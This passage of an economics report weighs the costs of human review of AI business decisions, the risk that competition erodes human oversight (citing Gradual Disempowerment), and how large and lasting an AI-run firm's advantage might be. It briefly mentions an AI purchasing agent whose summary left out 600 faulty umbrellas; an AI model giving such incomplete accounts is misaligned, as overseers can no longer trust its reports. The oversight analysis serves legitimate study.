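| 0.9 after a minute | Almost 100% |

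The loss is even smaller when the firm already faces a much longer delay. The umbrella chain waits six days for delivery, so an hour's review raises the error only from 71.8% of V to 72.0%. In a trading race, by contrast, an hour's delay would lose the whole prize.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose that an error of V costs the chain £1,000 on each order, that conditions have a correlation of 0.9 after a day, and that the data are fresh. An hour's delay then costs about £9. If the reviewer's time costs £31, each review costs about £40 in total. If one order in 100 contains a mistake worth £10,000 and the reviewer catches half of these mistakes, each review saves £50 on average, so the chain gains about £10 per order by keeping the reviewer. If the correlation were 0.9 after an hour instead, the delay alone would cost £190, and reviewing every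 order would lose money.

A one-hour review takes longer when the reviewer is busy with other work. In the simple queue model used for the police call handlers, the average delay is one divided by the spare capacity. If a reviewer can check ten changes a day and receives five, each change takes an average of a fifth of a day to get through review. If nine arrive, the average rises to a whole day, and if more than ten arrive, the queue keeps growing. AI can therefore lengthen review delays just by producing more work to check.

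People can also review the rules instead of each decision. Knight couldn't have asked a person to approve millions of trades, but a second technician could have checked the eight servers the night before without delaying any trades.

### Will competition remove the reviewer?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. As AI gets cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Its owners may prefer to keep people in charge, but the firm will lose customers and investors to less cautious competitors. Handing decisions to AI could make sense for each firm, even if the result is an economy that no longer responds to what people want.

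The company that He and colleagues studied shows how this could start. The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68% because there were more changes than they could check, and in many of the remaining reviews, people approved the change without comment. But the company was responding to its own target, so this isn't direct evidence of pressure from competitors. The drop in human review may also have been sensible if AI reviewers caught most of the same problems. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep human oversight, although its competitors are under the same pressure to release better models.

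One reply is that firms have to pay for their mistakes. Knight lost so much money that outside investors had to rescue it within days, which gave every other trading firm a good reason to check its software. Liability makes firms pay for harm to others too, but it works badly when the damage exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose review costs £1 million a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of causing £500 million of damage. On average, the review prevents £5 million of damage a year, so society gains £4 million after paying for it. A firm worth £50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss without review is £0.5 million a year, and it saves money by dropping the review. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged firms more for operating without review.

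A firm can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum order size or a rule that halts trading after a certain loss. A computer can enforce these within microseconds, so they barely slow decisions. An enforced $2 million limit could have prevented most of Knight's loss. A cap on unsold houses would have reduced the number Zillow bought at the wrong price, even without better forecasts. It's hard to choose limits that are low enough to stop expensive mistakes but high enough to allow good decisions. Competition may also push firms to raise their limits after a few years without large losses.

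Reviewing only the exceptions keeps some human judgment at a much lower cost. In the umbrella example, suppose that all the £10,000 mistakes occur in the largest 5% of orders. Reviewing only those would cost an average of £2 per order and still save £50. Even in the market where conditions change within hours, it would cost only about £11. A firm that reviews its exceptions would then probably beat one that reviews nothing.

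This depends on mistakes looking unusual. When the purchasing agent's summary left out the 600 faulty umbrellas, the order for 2,000 looked normal, so a reviewer who saw only unusual orders would not have seen it. Checking a few ordinary orders at random would help the firm estimate how many such mistakes it was missing.

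## How large would the advantage of an AI-run firm be, and would it last?

Faster decisions and better use of information would probably save an AI-run shop or factory between 1% and 5% of its sales. A company made up mostly of office staff might gain more than 10%. These figures leave out everything else that AI could do for a firm, which is mostly what people have in mind when they expect AI-run firms to take over whole industries.

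### The case for a very large advantage

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that an AI-run firm could copy its best workers. Google can't hire a thousand engineers as good as its best one, because there aren't a thousand such people. If that engineer were an AI system, Google could copy it, skills and judgment included, for the price of the computing power. Google could also afford to train it in far more fields than a person could study, because the cost would be spread across thousands of copies. Patel suggests copying whole teams too, so that a group that had worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once.

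Patel applies the same idea to managers. A chief executive can't review every code change or answer every customer, but copies of an AI executive could, and he imagines them replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. He thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year running the central AI that learns from all these copies, because one good strategic decision can be worth billions.

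AI-run firms could also copy themselves. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm made of software could reproduce whatever had worked, so the best-run firms would multiply.

Existing companies seem to be bad at copying good management from one of their factories to another. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson et al., 2019) surveyed about 35,000 American factories and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between factories of the same company.

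A separate survey gives a rough idea of what this costs. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, scored the management of more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. They assume, partly on the basis of a randomized trial, that a score one standard deviation higher raises productivity by 10%. If 40% of the variance lies within companies, the standard deviation within a company is √0.4, or 0.63, of the overall one. Improving a factory by that much would raise its productivity by about 6%. (The two surveys use different scales, and a company may have good reasons to run different factories differently.)

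Patel describes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he gives his overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

### Which advantages need AI managers?

Much of Patel's case doesn't depend on whether AI or people run the firm. If AI does an accountant's work for a tenth of the wage, a company with human managers can buy the same AI and save the same money. Cheap labor and copied specialists therefore give an AI-run firm a lead only over firms that don't use AI for such work. To beat a rival whose human managers use the same models, an AI-run firm needs faster decisions, better integration or better managers. The evidence from telegraphs, trucks and shops is relevant to speed and integration, but has very little bearing on copying managers or on AI that manages better than any person.

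Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a theoretical case for integration. Hayek's man on the spot knew which truck was half empty, but a head office can now often read such facts in a database. In their model, a company has N branches and its head office can keep track of K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of each branch manager's effort by λ. Without head office, a manager's effort is worth only a share α of its uncoordinated value. Central ownership is sure to work better if

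λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are ten branches and α is 0.2. If head office can follow only two branches, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be the better choice. If AI lets head office follow all ten, a 25% increase is enough. The model shows when central control becomes worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much extra profit central control brings.

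Large retailers collected some of this profit long ago. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a head-office system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. An AI-run chain would have to compete with companies like these.

There are other reasons to expect a smaller advantage than Patel describes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI may handle common situations well but fail in rare ones, for which it has little data. They also think local decisions may work better in turbulent times, and that laws may require people to make some decisions. Patel himself argues that a very large firm's plans could drift away from what customers want, because only profits and losses provide an unbiased test. He also expects more conflict between AI managers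 who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing.

Copies also share computing power, so a firm that doubles their number on a fixed budget halves how much thinking each can do. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster decisions, because even a firm that decided instantly would still have to wait for deliveries and customers.

### What earlier improvements were worth

| What became faster or better informed | Gain | Who kept it | Part of the business |
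|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton exports, by telegraph | 8% of export value | Growers, mills and their customers | How much to ship |
| Truck dispatch | 13% more loaded miles per shift | Probably customers, after a few years | Finding loads |
| Sardine sales, by mobile phone | 8% more profit and 4% lower prices | Fishermen and customers | Where to sell the catch |
| Zara's shipments | 3% to 4% more sales | Zara, at least at first | Dividing stock among shops |
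| Alibaba's restocking | 7% less stock | Alibaba, at least at first | How much to order |
| Factory forecasts | 1.5% to 2.9% more sales | Unknown | The whole factory |
| Stock trading | About $5 billion a year worldwide | A few very fast firms, before their costs | Races to trade |
| German gasoline prices | 15% higher margins | Gas stations, at drivers' expense | Setting prices |

Adding these percentages together would be a mistake, because most of them apply to one kind of decision, and a large improvement in a small part of a business may hardly affect the whole. Alibaba's 7% reduction in stock, for example, saved only about 13 million RMB a year in capital costs.

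### An estimate for three firms

No published study combines these effects, so the estimate below is original to this report. It compares an AI-run firm with a similar firm that has human managers. Both pay the same wages and use equally capable AI for the work itself, so that cheap labor doesn't affect the result.

The three firms are invented, and their costs are round guesses. For every £100 of sales:

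- The retailer spends £60 on goods, £2 on holding stock, £5 on trucking and £6 on office staff.
- The manufacturer spends £4 on trucking and £10 on office staff.
- The online software seller spends £50 on office staff, including its programmers, and has no stock or trucks.

| Source of the gain | Cautious assumption | Generous assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Putting goods in the right shops | 1% more sales | 4% more sales, the top of Zara's range |
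| Holding less stock | 7% lower costs, in line with Alibaba's reduction in stock | 38% lower costs, from halving both delivery times and batch sizes |
| Using data more widely: manufacturer | 1.45%, but only over the one factory in five that doesn't already use forecasting | 2.9% over every rival |
| Using data more widely: software seller | Nothing | 4.6%, as at large companies that relied more on data |
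| Filling trucks better | Nothing, since fleets have had the technology since the 1990s | Another 13% more loaded miles, which cuts costs by 11.5% |
| Spending less time in meetings | A quarter of the time | Three quarters of the time |

The last row starts from the 23% of working hours that employees at the Indian IT company spent in meetings and calls. Nobody has measured how much of that time an AI-run firm would save, so both fractions are guesses. They are meant to be net savings, after accounting for the messages and checks that AI agents need.

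For each £100 of sales, the gains are:

| | Retailer | Manufacturer | Software seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods in the right shops | £0.40 to £1.60 | | |
| Less stock | £0.14 to £0.77 | | |
| Wider use of data | | £0.29 to £2.90 | £0 to £4.60 |
| Fuller trucks | £0 to £0.58 | £0 to £0.46 | |
| Less time in meetings | £0.34 to £1.03 | £0.57 to £1.71 | £2.85 to £8.56 |
| Total | £0.88 to £3.98 | £0.86 to £5.07 | £2.85 to £13.16 |

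For example, 4% more sales bring the retailer £4, but it has to spend £2.40 on the extra goods, so it keeps £1.60.

Some boxes are empty to avoid counting the same gain twice. The retailer's data helps it stock its shops better, and the stock figures already count that gain. The manufacturer's figure for data covers the whole factory, so it should already include the benefit of better-planned stock. The retailer's two gains from stock may still overlap, because a chain can use a better forecast either to sell more or to hold less stock, and the generous case assumes it does both in full. The estimate also leaves out the correlation between fast decisions and profit in management surveys, because good managers could be the cause of both.

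Faster pricing could also add to profits. If the retailer gained the same profit lead of about 3 percentage points as the faster firm in the earlier example, that lead would be worth about £1.30 per £100 of sales. But the extra profit would come from higher prices, so the retailer couldn't also use it to undercut its rivals.

The software seller's result is the least reliable, because most of it depends on the guess about meetings. The manufacturer's generous total could also be too low. Going from monthly to daily forecasts would raise that total to about £12 under the larger estimate based on government regulation, but that estimate is too implausible to use even in the generous case.

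### Compared with the gaps between existing firms

Productivity already differs widely between firms. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs.

This makes the estimated advantage of an AI-run factory look small. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a gain of 5% would move a median factory to about the 58th percentile, and the cautious estimate of 0.9% would move it only to the 51st. An otherwise average AI-run factory would still be less productive than many human-run factories today.

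Better management could matter more. In the survey of 34 countries, firms at the 90th percentile for management scored 2.55 standard deviations higher than firms at the 10th. At 10% higher productivity per standard deviation, the difference in productivity is about 25%. Bloom and colleagues compare this with a total gap of about 90% in American manufacturing and conclude that management accounts for 28% of the gap there, and for an average of 19% across several countries.

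On the same assumption, a factory that improved from average management to the 90th percentile would gain about 13%, more than twice the generous estimate for speed and integration. The two gains overlap, because good managers also track what is happening and act on it.

The 10% figure is uncertain. When Bloom and colleagues compared different firms, a management score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 15% more output from the same labor and capital. When they followed the same firms over time, the difference was only about 3%. Errors in the scores could have made the 3% estimate too low, since they matter more when researchers look at small changes. Well-managed firms may also have other advantages that inflate the 15% estimate.

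The much larger advantage Patel describes would have to come mainly from copying and ability. If productivity is spread evenly around the middle, a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 39% more than an average one with the same inputs. An AI-run firm that could copy everything the best factories did would have a large lead over most of its rivals. But it couldn't copy their locations or their customers' loyalty, either of which could account for part of that 39%.

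### From lower costs to market share

A firm with lower costs can charge less and sell more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 5, a price 1% below a rival's raises sales relative to that rival by about 5%. For larger differences, the formula is

relative sales = (relative price)^(−5)

Bloom and colleagues use an elasticity of 5 in their model, though it varies between products. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% lower price raises relative sales by 69% (0.9^(−5) = 1.69).

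| Price below rivals' | Extra sales, elasticity of 5 | Extra sales, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 29% | 11% |
| 10% | 69% | 23% |
| 13% | 101% | 32% |

A cost advantage of a few percent can noticeably shift market shares. If ten equal firms share a market and one cuts its price by 10%, its share rises from 10% to about 16%. In a market with two equal firms, the same cut raises a firm's share from 50% to 63%.

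The firm also has a reason to grow instead of just taking a bigger margin. Suppose each item costs £80 to make and sells for £100. If the firm's costs fall by 10%, to £72, and it keeps the same price, its profit per item rises by 40%, from £20 to £28. If it instead cuts the price to £90, it earns £18 per item but sells 69% more items, so its total profit rises by 52%.

Once rivals reach the same costs and also charge £90, the firm loses those extra sales but still earns only £18 per item. Its profit returns to the original level if lower prices raise sales across the market by 11%, and falls below that level if sales rise by less. Customers then keep nearly all the benefit.

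The formula becomes less believable for very large differences. If factories passed on all of their productivity advantage in lower prices, it would predict that a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity sells 26 times as much as one at the 10th. Syverson reports that more productive factories do charge less and are more likely to survive, but many less productive ones stay in business. Their customers may be nearby, loyal or looking for something slightly different.

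### How soon could rivals catch up?

A firm gains hardly any lead just by being the first to sign up for an AI model. Leading AI companies sell access to most of their models, so a rival can usually rent the same one on the same day.

Firms can also buy faster models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In Moonshot's own tests, the two models perform about equally well. Customers can pay twice the standard price for a version of Kimi that runs two to three times as fast.

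If an AI company refused to serve a firm's rivals, the rivals could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

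Published tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference.

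These delays are counted from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A company that ran its own shops or software business on an unreleased model could therefore keep using a better model than its rivals could rent. It would have to give up or postpone the income from selling access to that model. Outsiders can't easily tell how large this lead is, so exclusive access is one of the hardest advantages to estimate.

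### Leads that take longer to copy

Reorganizing a business takes much longer than renting an AI model. Truck dispatchers needed several years to benefit from on-board computers, and factories that were late to adopt forecasting took years to catch up with earlier adopters.

Syverson gives a rough measure of how quickly productivity leads fade in general. On average, a firm that is 10% more productive than its industry in one year is still 6% to 8% ahead the next. At that rate, a lead halves in about one and a half to three years.

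Suppose the retailer has sales of £1 billion and gains £40 million a year, as in the generous case. If rivals catch up after four months, it earns an extra £13 million. If its lead fades by 30% a year instead, the extra profit adds up to about £133 million over time. In this example, a better organization is worth ten times as much as a few months' access to a better model. (Random errors in measured productivity can make leads seem to fade faster than they do, while some lasting leads come from things that rivals can't copy, such as a good location.)

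Private data may also protect a firm. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but can't legally take Tesla's driving software or the data behind it. He expects data and other intellectual property to become more valuable if everybody can copy skilled workers. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, the companies with the most data on successful management are in the best position to start new ones, until regulators break up monopolies.

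But Amazon's forecasts improved less and less with each extra week of data. If the part of the error that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, it is twice as large for a rival with 100 weeks as for a firm with 400. After both collect another 300 weeks, it is only about a third larger for the rival. A lead in data should last longer when rivals can't collect the same kind of data, for example because they have no cars on the road.

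A firm can also use a temporary lead to grow. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. One earns 10% a year on its capital and the other earns 14%. If the difference lasts for ten years, the second firm ends up 43% larger. If its four-point lead shrinks by 30% a year, it ends up only about 12% larger. It keeps that extra size even after the lead has almost gone, and can use it to negotiate better prices or collect more data.

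How much the firm wants to grow depends on the kind of advantage it has. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that coordinates better can make firms prefer to be larger, but AI that raises productivity by the same proportion at every size doesn't, as long as the mix of workers stays the same. Klein and Wieczorek point out that AI also makes it cheaper to buy from other companies, which gives a successful firm less reason to do everything itself.

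Promises to customers can also limit growth. In *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?*, Zinner (2026) imagines a company whose AI agents connect online shops to their accounting software. The agents can take on dozens of new customers a month without any new staff, but the company also promises to pay for correcting the books when its software makes a mistake. It needs enough money or insurance to back every promise.

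Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of needing a £5,000 correction in a given year. Its average yearly bill is £50,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than £100,000 in a year. But if the same faulty example has spread to every connection, there might be a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average bill is the same, but the company would need £5 million to survive a year when that happened. A firm that copies one AI system everywhere runs this risk, and may have to grow more slowly or pay more for insurance.

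### What much more capable AI would change

Several of these findings describe the limits of people or of early AI systems. A capable AI system might redesign a trucking company's dispatch office in a week and then copy the result to every depot. A lead that used to last for years could become easier to gain and easier for rivals to close. Factories would change more slowly, because reorganizing them means physically moving machines.

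Amazon's experience with data may not carry over either. Its forecasting models barely improved when given data on more products, but a system with a better understanding of why people buy things might be able to use cookbook sales to predict demand for knives. The losses at AI-run cafés and start-ups are even weaker evidence about future systems. Agents have improved very quickly at freelance projects, and their market judgment could improve quickly too.

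The estimate for the three firms would also leave out the most valuable things such a system might do, because it measures only the gains from running an existing business better. A more capable AI might invent a better product or find a much cheaper way to make the old one. If it raised an average factory's productivity by 39%, to the 90th percentile, and the factory passed the whole gain on to customers, its price would fall by 28%. With an elasticity of 5, the factory would then sell about five times as much as an average rival.

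Other findings depend much less on how capable the AI is. Even perfectly fresh information can't save a firm more than it was losing because of stale information. When traders race for the same out-of-date price, only one can win, however capable they all are. And if every factory in an industry raised its productivity by 39%, their relative prices wouldn't change, so none would gain market share.
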